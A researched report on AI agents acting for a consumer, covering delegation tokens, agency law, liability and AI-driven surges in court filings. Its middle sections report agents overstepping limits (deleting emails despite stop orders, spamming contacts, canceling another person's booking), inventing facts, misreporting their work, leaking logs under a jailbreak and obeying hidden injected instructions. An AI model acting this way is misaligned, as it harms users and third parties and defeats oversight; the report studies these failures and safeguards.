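OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect are widely used, including by software agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, relies mainly on OAuth for authorization. Ana can therefore already give a software agent limited access to a service that supports OAuth. But she has no standard delegation token that she could expect an unfamiliar shop or a benefits agency to recognize. In a March submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, acknowledged a gap between what people expect of these systems and what organizations have implemented.

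The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has made the most progress on carrying permissions from one organization to another. By August 2026 it had approved a specification for doing this, called identity chaining, for publication as a proposed standard. The human-approval mechanism that DeCock describes was still an early draft. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group has adopted and replaced with its own draft, mostly explains how to combine existing standards. That seems sensible given how many new ones people are suggesting. By one count that DeCock cites, individuals had submitted more than 70 drafts to the OAuth working group alone.

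Anyone can submit such a draft, so its existence is weak evidence that institutions will adopt it. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) proposes standard fields for a software agent's owner and capabilities, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to record evidence of the user's consent. Outside the IETF, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is developing an open standard that would connect the principal, the authority she gave and the particular copy of the software that is acting. If the shop adopts one format and Ana's operator another, the shop will not be able to use her token, even though it is valid.

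In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation approved two working group drafts on authorization. One covers requests that a system cannot allow until someone approves or consents, and could suit the change of address in Ana's case.

NIST's February concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for software agents. The project would focus on software that organizations use internally and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" out of its first phase. To a benefits agency, Ana's software agent is external and untrusted, so the project would not initially cover her appeal. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a talk on November 10, reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses and still describes the project as planned. Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines in September on protecting tokens from theft and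 misuse. In a series of blog posts, it has also argued that software agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

US government agencies have made little more progress with their own software agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish the agents' identity across agencies.

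The European Union has the clearest official provision for acting on someone else's behalf, but it is for people and organizations. The EU's 2024 digital identity regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official identity data and other certified documents, by the end of 2026. The regulation covers people who represent others and provides for documents that prove powers and mandates. If Ana and Tomás lived in the EU, Tomás could in principle use his wallet to show an institution that he may act for Ana, provided that a reliable source had recorded the mandate. Ana's operator, as a company, might be able to do the same. Its software could not hold a mandate, but the operator could base a delegation token on its own mandate.

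### When one software agent passes work to another

Suppose Ana's operator does not handle credit disputes itself. Its software agent passes her complaint to an agent run by a specialist firm, and that agent sends her bank statements to a third agent for analysis. The credit bureau receives a complaint from a company Ana has never heard of.

Identity chaining addresses part of this problem. The operator's authorization server issues a short-lived grant addressed to the specialist firm's server, which verifies it and issues its own token. The specialist firm can then see who made the original request and what she authorized. This works only if the second server trusts the first, and each additional company needs a similar arrangement.

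The limits must also still apply when one software agent hands work to another. South and colleagues propose that the receiving agent should translate the limits into rules for its own system and send these back for approval. In their example, a project management system requests financial data from an accounting system, which responds by offering read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Both sides keep a record. For Ana's complaint, a sensible rule would let each handover narrow her mandate but never widen it. Her access-request token is stricter and, like a power of attorney that doesn't expressly permit delegation, allows no handover.

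Existing records are often too incomplete to reconstruct such a chain. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, write that logs tend to record isolated events and do not consistently show who delegated what or what the user intended. An OpenID Foundation white paper from October 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, raised related problems, including the difficulty of distinguishing a user's own actions from those of her software, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. If Ana's complaint wrongly states that she reported a theft to the police, the bureau may need records from three companies to find out where the mistake arose.

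### What a valid token leaves open

That false statement would pass every check in the access-request example, because Ana authorized a complaint about this debt, the right software sent it, and nobody altered it on the way. A signature protects a statement from tampering whether or not the statement is true. The bureau would still have to examine the facts, and it should not treat a complaint as more credible because the token is valid.

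A token doesn't show that Ana understood the filing either. She may have approved "submit a benefit appeal" without knowing that she could appeal only once. Kasselman and colleagues leave others to work out how to turn a user's plain-language goal into a list of permissions. Booth and colleagues list several related questions without answering them, including how software could convey the intent behind its actions.

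Operators could close some of this gap by having Ana sign a hash of the final text, so that her approval covers only this complaint. If the software changed a word afterwards, her signature would no longer match. She could still sign without reading, and she would lose much of the convenience of a standing instruction. The extra step is hardly worthwhile for opt-outs, but it seems justified for an appeal that she can make only once.

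### People without a digital identity

Some people lack a smartphone, a stable phone number or the documents needed to set up a digital identity. Others have these things but do not control them. If Ana has just left her partner, he may still have access to the account she would use to log in. She may urgently need her benefits just when she is least able to produce a valid token.

Accepting tokens alongside other proof makes life easier for people who have them, but an institution that accepts only tokens wrongfully refuses everyone else. The EU regulation makes wallets voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who choose not to use them. California's rules allow authorized agents to use a signed permission and don't require any particular technology.

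A strict token requirement could also exclude Ana if she runs her own software. South and colleagues say that self-hosted software agents can use their framework, but each institution decides which providers to trust. If the shop trusts only a few large companies, it may reject the software on her laptop, even though the law treats that software's filings as her own acts.

### Who can see what Ana files

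Proof of identity can also let others follow Ana from one institution to the next. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID Provider could track a software agent's dealings across many services. Ana's provider could learn that she is disputing a debt and appealing a benefit decision in the same month. The provider might also be the company she is complaining about.

The provider can give each institution a different identifier for Ana, which makes it harder for two institutions to combine their records. This works for an opt-out tied to a browser, but the credit bureau needs her real name to find her file. Using different identifiers also does not stop the provider from seeing which institutions she deals with.

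South and colleagues consider verifiable credentials more private. These are signed digital documents that Ana can keep and show without involving the issuer each time. She can also reveal only part of one, such as the fact that she lives in California. But developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already provides, such as revocation. If an institution asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid, the issuer learns that Ana has used it. The issuer could avoid this by publishing a list of all revoked credentials for institutions to download.

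But accountability requires some tracking. Kasselman and colleagues want every deployment to keep tamper-evident records of the agent, the person it acted for, what it did and when. They also want tokens to reveal as little as possible, and advise institutions to log a token's number or hash instead of the whole token. The records would help Ana if the software exceeded her mandate, but they would also create a history of the rights she has exercised. She might accept that for a benefit appeal. When she sends an opt-out, the shop can avoid the problem by not asking who she is, as it already does when her browser sends the Global Privacy Control signal.

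## How do software agents exceed their mandate, and who answers for it?

A software agent can exceed Ana's mandate in several ways, and a computer can check for only some of them. For example, a delegation token can stop the agent from changing her address at the shop. It is less able to stop the agent from giving up her appeal in a letter to the benefits agency, because the token permits letters.

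### How a filing goes beyond the mandate

The most common reason software agents exceed their mandate is a vague instruction. Suppose Ana types "get that shop out of my life", meaning it should stop selling her data. The agent sends the opt-out but also closes her account, and she loses the receipts she needed for a warranty claim. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law and computer science share this problem, since nobody can list every limit in advance. A human helper who is unsure has a reason to ask, because he may have to pay for his mistakes.

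A software agent can also invent a fact. Ana's complaint to the credit bureau only needs to explain that the debt is not hers. The agent adds that she was abroad when someone opened the account, because such letters often include that detail. She authorized the complaint but not that sentence. False legal citations in complaints are a similar error.

Some acts give up a right. If the benefits agency offers to restore half of Ana's benefit in return for her dropping the appeal, software whose goal is to resolve the dispute may accept without asking her. It may also agree to give the agency more time, which waives a deadline that protected her.

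Prompt injection can also make a software agent exceed its mandate. A debt collector could answer Ana's complaint with a document that includes an instruction, in white type on a white page, to confirm that she owes the money. If the software agent obeys, Ana may lose more than the complaint, because in some US states acknowledging an old debt in writing can restart the period for suing over it.

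Software can also keep acting after its mandate lapses. Ana settles matters with the shop by phone and cancels her subscription, but a scheduled task sends another access request the next month.

Finally, the operator and Ana may want different things. An operator that earns a fee for each closed case gets paid sooner if its software accepts the agency's first offer. Ana would see a settlement and a positive summary, and might never learn that most people who refuse the first offer do better.

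Some of these acts turn out well for the principal, who can then ratify them, but she can only ratify or object to the acts she finds out about.

### What went wrong in 2026

Many of the reported incidents involve OpenClaw, an open-source software agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read email, send messages and execute commands. In the incident closest to a legal filing, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute over a claim with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. Li, the actuary who wrote the paper, gives the incident one sentence, cites a company's blog, and doesn't explain what the user had approved or how the claim ended. The account is therefore weak evidence about what the agent was authorized to do, but it suggests that an institution may act on a message from an agent.

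Better-documented incidents involve other kinds of acts. In February, OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident database whose summaries are AI-generated. Yue had told the software to confirm before acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses its earlier conversation to save space. The software lost her instruction during compaction.

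A screenshot on developer Simon Willison's blog shows that the user told the software three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. It carried on, and she had to run to her computer. An instruction in a chat window is therefore less reliable than a limit that other software enforces.

Other users found that the software wrote to people they had not chosen. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his text messages. OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) records that the software created dating profiles for users, sometimes without their knowledge.

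In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, a reporter showed how easily an outsider can redirect such software. A software agent promoting an event refused to list the other journalists it had contacted, but when the reporter asked for its raw activity logs instead, it sent their names and some of their emails. It also revealed that another software agent on the team had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval. A debt collector who wanted to read Ana's correspondence could try asking for the logs too.

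An agent that exceeds its mandate can harm someone other than its user. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a gym's booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation. The agent canceled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, then reported that its user had moved from fourth to third.

None of these incidents involved a privacy request or a benefit appeal, and news reports do not show how common such failures are. But the opportunity for them is growing. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) notes that since August, users have been able to let Claude send email without asking them to approve each message. The entry lists no actual harm.

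### How often software leaves the task

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often this happens. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless programming tasks to four products built on six models. In one task, the user asks the software to tidy a folder containing two worthless files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. A run counts as overeager if the software changes something (by deleting the passwords, for example) or reads something sensitive without the user's explicit or implied permission.

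The researchers used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In three products that usually proceed without asking, the software exceeded its task in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the product and model. In a fourth, which asks before continuing, it did so in 0.2 to 4.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its task in 1.1 percent of runs in one product and 27.7 percent in another, so the program around a model can matter as much as the model.

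Clear limits also helped. In one product, the software never exceeded its task when the prompt stated what the user had consented to. When the researchers removed only that passage, the rate of overreach rose from zero to 17.1 percent. This supports writing down Ana's mandate, provided the software does not lose it, as Yue's did.

The rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the scenarios contained deliberate traps. The scenarios also involved programming rather than correspondence, and companies have released newer models since May.

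Newer models are not always better at staying within a task. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help.

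Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task meets friction. Legal filings often meet friction. If the shop ignores Ana's first access request, she wants the software to persist, but not to try her former partner's login. The failure to report accurately may be the more serious problem for her, because if she reads a false summary, she has no reason to object to what the software did.

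### Narrow grants and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to give the software fewer permissions, as Ana's access-request token does. But software can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that some of the software practitioners it studied had experienced this.

Several permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the software to copy the raw invoices into a report and then request permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file both look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem. Ana's software agent could send her bank statements to the credit bureau in the same way, when she meant to share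 only proof of address.

Deciding which acts a rule covers is difficult too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to sort software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting files. When Yan simulated a rule that banned one category, the system let through 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4 percent of those it should have allowed.

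*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial products. In early summer 2026, the commercial products often left users with a fairly crude choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer whose decisions they could hardly see or control.

### Do people read what they approve?

One objection to confirmation prompts is that people click "approve" without reading them, and there is good evidence that some stop looking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of software damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had not explained what the command would do.

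Yan tested what people do when they still see the prompts. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action, and a second saw only those that an automatic reviewer forwarded. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

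People who decided on every action approved 40 percent of the excessive ones, which is a high failure rate. Most of them (88 percent) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were traveling. These two rates would have been about the same if nobody had read the prompts. Many people probably thought the phone call was useful, even though they had not asked for it. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to about a third.

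Letting people write their own rules did not help. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who chose "never" no longer saw those prompts, so the people still answering them were more permissive. But people who wrote rules also blocked fewer excessive actions overall than people who did not, about 40 percent against 60 percent. The automatic reviewer flagged all seven excessive actions, and people still approved them 46 percent of the time.

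The content of the prompt also matters. Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and had them make 12 decisions each, half of which were about actions that broke the user's stated limits.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
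| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People given more information approved fewer forbidden actions, but they also took longer and blocked slightly more legitimate ones. It is uncertain whether organizing the facts around the consequence helps, since the study was small and the margin of error on the adjusted difference includes zero. Commercial prompts tend to resemble those at the top of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most show a raw command on a single line.

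For Ana's appeal, a preview of the exact text might read, "Thank you for explaining the decision. I do not need to take this further." She could check every word and still not realize that sending it ends her appeal. A prompt that explained the consequence would tell her that the agency will close her case and that the deadline for a new appeal has passed. The exact text is more useful for catching invented facts, because Ana knows, for example, whether she was abroad.

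The objection is therefore partly right. Suppose software wrongly proposes to withdraw 100 appeals, and people respond as they did in Hossain and colleagues' study. They would let 55 withdrawals through with a short description and about 24 with the best prompt. That is a large improvement, but confirmation should not be the only protection for an act that cannot be undone.

### Logs, revocation and time to withdraw

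Logs help people work out what happened, but only after the filing has been sent. They may also be unreliable if the model writes them, since OpenAI's evaluation suggests that a model's account of its own actions can be false. The surrounding program should therefore record the exact text of each message. Hossain and colleagues built their monitor this way. When they let it block actions automatically, forbidden effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one software agent. But the monitor traced where files came from, which would not reveal that a sentence about Ana's travels was false.

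Revocation stops future acts if it takes effect outside the software. Yue's messages failed because they relied on the program she was trying to stop to obey them. If Ana revokes a token with her login provider, the shop's system rejects the next request whatever the software does. The software can email the agency without that token, so she would also have to cut off its access to her email account.

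A cancellation period gives people time to notice a mistake. The benefits agency could treat any message that ends an appeal as provisional for 14 days, and tell Ana by post or phone how to cancel the message. This would work even if her operator had no safeguards, and the agency would not have to guess whether software wrote the message. But cases would stay open longer, and some people would miss the notice.

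Such a period is useless after a disclosure, since the shop cannot take back Ana's file. A delay before the disclosure would work, because the shop could notify her and wait a week without missing its 45-day deadline.

### Ana's withdrawn appeal

Suppose none of these safeguards exists. Ana has appealed against a $200 cut to her monthly benefits and tells her software agent to "sort out the benefits problem as quickly as possible". The agency emails an explanation of its decision and asks whether she still wants a hearing. The software replies that she does not, and the agency closes the case. Ana finds out a week later, after the deadline for a new appeal has passed.

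Whether the withdrawal binds her depends on who ran the software and what she had told the agency.

| Arrangement | Does the withdrawal bind Ana? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the software on her own laptop | Probably | The message counts as her own act |
| The operator runs it, and she has told the agency nothing about the operator | Probably not | She gave no authority to withdraw, and nothing she did suggested otherwise |
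| The operator runs it, and she has named it as her representative without stating limits | Probably | Apparent authority |
| The operator holds her notarized power of attorney over claims and benefits | Very probably | The document covers settling claims, and the law protects good-faith reliance |
| Her delegation token forbids withdrawals, and the agency has received it | Probably not | The agency could see the limit |

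The table is based on the assumption that a court would not read "sort out the problem" as permission to give up. A human representative could hardly believe that Ana wanted to lose $200 a month. Oddly, the more formal the proof of authority she has given, such as the power of attorney, the harder it may be for her to disown a mistake.

Ana's actual arrangement is harder to classify because the operator's software writes from her own email account. The agency will argue that it received a clear message from her address and had no reason to suspect anyone else was involved. She can reply that access to an inbox does not show authority, as in the case where a man bought railcars using a company's email address. But the railcar seller knew it was dealing with someone other than the company's owner, whereas the agency thought it was dealing with Ana. No settled rule decides between these arguments.

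Even if the withdrawal binds her at first, she may be able to undo it. She should write to the agency immediately, because a long silence could look like ratification. Her letter should explain that she did not approve the message, attach the log and ask the agency to reinstate the appeal. Much then depends on the agency's rules for reopening a case and on whether the agency should have noticed that something was wrong.

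There is also a good argument that the agency's reliance deserves less protection than a seller's. A seller who ships goods in reliance on an order loses something if the buyer disowns it. The agency has only closed a file, and it has a duty to pay Ana the right amount. But an agency cannot reopen every case whose outcome the claimant regrets, and people could blame software for their own decisions. A short, fixed period for reinstatement would address both concerns, since no one would have to prove what Ana had been thinking.

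### Can she recover from the operator?

If the agency refuses to reinstate the appeal, Ana's remaining option is to claim against the operator. As her representative, the operator would be liable for exceeding its authority and failing to take ordinary care. If a court treated the operator only as a software supplier, she would have to rely on the contract, consumer law or negligence.

Courts have begun to consider whether a supplier can be liable directly. Li describes a California case against Workday, a human resources company, over alleged discrimination by its applicant-screening software. In July 2024, the court allowed the case to proceed on the basis that Workday could be liable, not only an employer that used the software. The decision concerned employment law and did not settle who was at fault, so it offers Ana only limited encouragement.

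Ana would also need to prove her loss. Clients who sue a lawyer over a missed deadline generally have to show that they would have won the original case, and a court might ask the same of her. If her appeal would have restored $200 a month for two years, her loss is $4,800. But if she pays $10 a month and the operator's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, she might recover only $120. Whether the limit holds depends on state law and on how badly the operator behaved. An operator that knew its software withdrew appeals without asking would have a harder time enforcing the limit than one whose software failed once, unexpectedly.

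A person who runs open-source software on her own computer has even less protection, because she is her own operator. She might have a claim against the company that supplied the model, but it never agreed to handle her appeal. Li also notes that such incidents leave little audit trail and that insurers do not yet know how to price the risk.

### What the operator owes its users

An operator that acts as a legal representative owes its users loyalty, so it may not secretly profit from its position. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who sends a representative to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the representative finds them for $9,000, he cannot bill the buyer $10,000 and keep the difference. An operator that recovered $900 for Ana and reported $800 would break the same rule. An operator would very likely also break it by taking a commission from a credit bureau for steering complaints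 toward quick settlements without Ana's informed consent.

The duty of loyalty also helps when instructions are vague. According to the commentary that Riedl and Desai cite, the duty means that a person does not have to list everything a representative may not do. For example, Ana does not have to write "do not sell my appeal".

An operator may try to avoid the duty by stating in its terms that it is not her representative. Courts generally look at what the parties did, so that statement may not protect a company that files, negotiates and settles for its customers. But litigation would be slow, and expensive compared with most of the sums involved, which makes a clear statutory duty attractive. California's limits on how authorized agents use personal data are a partial model, but they do not cover an operator that handles her benefit appeal.

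A software agent that fights someone's disputes learns about her debts, income and health, and the company behind it may be especially tempted to misuse that data. The Consumer Federation of America warns in *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026) that software agents give companies more data and trust but even less responsibility, and that this could help them set prices based on what they know about each customer.

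### The case against DoNotPay

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has already acted against DoNotPay, a London-based company that sold automated legal help. DoNotPay charged US subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It offered to write demand letters, prepare small claims lawsuits and challenge parking tickets, and advertised that customers could sue anyone at the press of a button.

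The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that the service fell far short of these promises. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault needed to give only a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot then asked a further question, but gave the same irrelevant answer whatever she added. It then produced a half-page letter that repeated her phrase, demanded money and threatened a lawsuit. Subscribers complained that the service had not asked for relevant facts and had generated unusable documents.

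DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check the features' quality or accuracy. The service connected to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but nobody had trained any part of the service on a comprehensive and current collection of laws and court decisions. A quotation that the website attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site for young people's writing.

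Another feature supposedly checked a small company's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the feature did not do this and that some advertised documents were not available. The complaint had two counts, one for false or unsupported claims that the service worked like a human lawyer and one for false claims about the website check and the missing features.

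DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated January 14, 2025, requires it to pay $193,000. The company may not claim that a product works like a human lawyer, or performs any other professional service, unless it has reliable evidence from tests or studies by qualified people. It also may not misrepresent its products' features, their ability to find legal violations or the legal fees they save. It had to notify people who subscribed from 2021 through 2023. The order lasts 20 years, and DoNotPay must keep records and report on its compliance for part of that time.

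The FTC announced that its commissioners had unanimously approved the order after five public comments. Two advocacy groups had asked for additional terms, including warnings about inaccurate advice, independent audits and limits on the data the company collects. The FTC (2025) declined, replying that the order already matched the allegations.

The case is therefore about advertising. The order does not require DoNotPay to ask customers before it sends a letter, to avoid conflicts of interest or to compensate customers whose claims it ruins. An operator that promised less could offer the same poor letters without violating these terms. The order also does not prevent a company from advertising a service as being as good as a lawyer if it is. Models have improved greatly since the FTC captured DoNotPay's website in 2023, so an operator might now be able to produce evidence for that claim on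 some tasks.

### Who may give legal advice

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice or represent other people in court, although anyone may represent themselves. A company that breaks this rule commits unauthorized practice of law. An unlicensed person who argues someone else's case before a judge clearly breaks it, but it is much less clear whether a company does so when its software asks questions and fills in a form.

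DoNotPay ran into these rules before the FTC acted. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened an investigation in November 2021. According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay's chief executive promised two months later to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. Gizmodo reports that in early 2023, DoNotPay dropped a plan to use its software in a courtroom after threats from state bars. In June 2023, the California bar sent a cease-and-desist notice alleging unauthorized practice, and the company replied that it had removed every product that generated legal documents. The complaint mentions no court ruling on whether the bar was right.

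An operator takes little risk in sending Ana's opt-out and access request, because California expressly lets companies send them. A complaint to a credit bureau is mostly a statement of facts. The benefit appeal is more difficult. Some agencies let non-lawyers represent people, but that permission does not necessarily cover a company whose software decides which legal arguments to make.

These rules protect people from services that write a half-page letter about a serious assault. But someone with a $200 dispute will rarely hire a lawyer, so if the rules keep software from helping, that person may not appeal at all. The rules could also discourage useful warnings. Telling Ana that a message would end her only appeal, and that the deadline for another has passed, applies the law to her situation and so comes close to legal advice. A cautious operator might leave the warning out and show her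 only the text of the letter.

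## Are software agents already swamping public bodies and courts?

AI-written text is clearly adding to the work of many courts and complaint bodies, but there is very little evidence that software agents are filing by themselves in large numbers. Nobody has yet shown how much of the growth in filings is due to AI. Flooding is an AI-caused rise in the number or complexity of filings that strains the institution receiving them. If Ana's software wrongly withdraws her appeal, a benefits agency can correct the mistake with a phone call, but it cannot phone everyone if appeals double or if each one arrives with eighty pages of legal argument.

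### Eighty-four suspected floods

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched for flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and courts. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services where it might be happening. Models then gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer decided which to keep.

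A case had to meet three criteria: AI could plausibly make filing cheaper, there was evidence that the number or nature of filings had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change. Only 84 cases, fewer than one in 25, met all three.

| Finding | Cases | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials blamed AI | 58 | 69% |
| Only outside sources blamed AI | 26 | 31% |
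| The main cause was cheap generated text | 73 | 87% |
| Filings became more numerous | 50 | 60% |
| Filings became longer or more complex | 76 | 90% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |

Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

The software was mostly not very autonomous, despite the paper's title. Schmitz and colleagues count an ordinary chatbot as an AI agent if it can use tools such as web search. In almost all their cases, people had a chatbot write the text and then did the rest themselves, including finding the right form and submitting it. Most of these filings are therefore plainly the filer's own, like a letter that Ana reads and sends herself. Institutions have more reason to worry about how long the filings will take to read than about whether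 the filers authorized them.

However, autonomous filing may be more common than the dataset suggests. Officials notice a 4,000-page letter, but they can't tell whether Ana or her software filled in a short online form.

Every case is in the dataset because somebody blamed AI for a surge, and in 69 percent of cases that person was an official. This does not show that AI caused 69 percent of the surges. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and in some of those, volume began rising before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

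Schmitz and colleagues accept that their design cannot show causation, but argue that any other explanation would require many separate bodies to have made the same mistake independently. That independence is doubtful, because officials in different countries read the same news about chatbots, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame AI rather than its own delays. Most of the strain that Schmitz and colleagues found was moderate.

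### Plaintiffs without lawyers

Better evidence comes from the US federal courts, which have long recorded whether each party has a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzes about 2.8 million civil cases filed from fiscal year 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent afterwards. Their average quarterly filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly.

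The share had hardly changed for years before the release, then climbed by about three percentage points a year, with no clear jump at the release itself. Gradual adoption of the technology could explain this pattern, but so could anything else that got gradually worse after 2022. The increase was large in civil rights cases and negligible in intellectual property. The share fell in Social Security cases, which are the federal cases most like Ana's benefit appeal.

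To look for AI writing in the complaints themselves, Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 of them from two categories with large increases. AI prose tends to have more even sentence lengths, more of certain words and a more varied vocabulary. The method ranks each complaint from 0 to 1 on each feature and flags it if the three ranks add up to more than 2.25. For example, a complaint with more even sentence lengths than 90 percent of the others, more AI-typical words than 80 percent and a more varied vocabulary than 60 percent would score 2.3 and be flagged.

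Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that also passed. The net share was 13.9 percent among complaints written without a court form and 4.3 percent among those on court forms, which leave less room for prose.

This method detects a writing style, so it measures AI use only indirectly. It misses a plaintiff who asks a chatbot about the law and then writes the complaint herself. It could also flag someone who picked up the style from reading AI text, and subtracting the share flagged before ChatGPT does not correct for that. It is weak evidence that the flagged share rose almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users, because nearly anything that grew steadily over those eleven quarters would have done the same. It is more persuasive that the three features increasingly appear together. All three were high in 2.08 percent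 of freely written complaints before ChatGPT and in 8.31 percent afterwards.

| Freely written complaints after ChatGPT's release | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among closed cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among closed cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
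| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints look more like a lawyer's work but fail more often. The difference in wins is weak evidence because only about three of the 47 flagged cases succeeded. The difference in dismissals is better supported, but it does not show that using a chatbot harms a good case. Easier drafting may lead more people with weak claims to file, and chatbots that agree with their users may persuade them that those claims are strong. Many recent cases are also still open, so quick failures are overrepresented among the closed ones.

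Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people represented themselves in 16.8 percent of cases in fiscal 2025, up from a long-run average of about 11 percent. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Shah and Levy relied partly on the same court database, so this is hardly independent confirmation. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 such cases for 2026 as of May.

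Shah and Levy also measured workload by counting docket entries, which are the motions, responses, orders and hearing notices in a case's official record. In the first 180 days of a case without a lawyer, the average rose from 16.9 entries to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total number of entries per court rose 158 percent. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so people who represent themselves don't account for all of the increase. Yet cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic.

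They also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0 percent in 2023 to 18.0 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably contains too few by people without a lawyer, so these figures don't measure the share of self-represented people who use AI.

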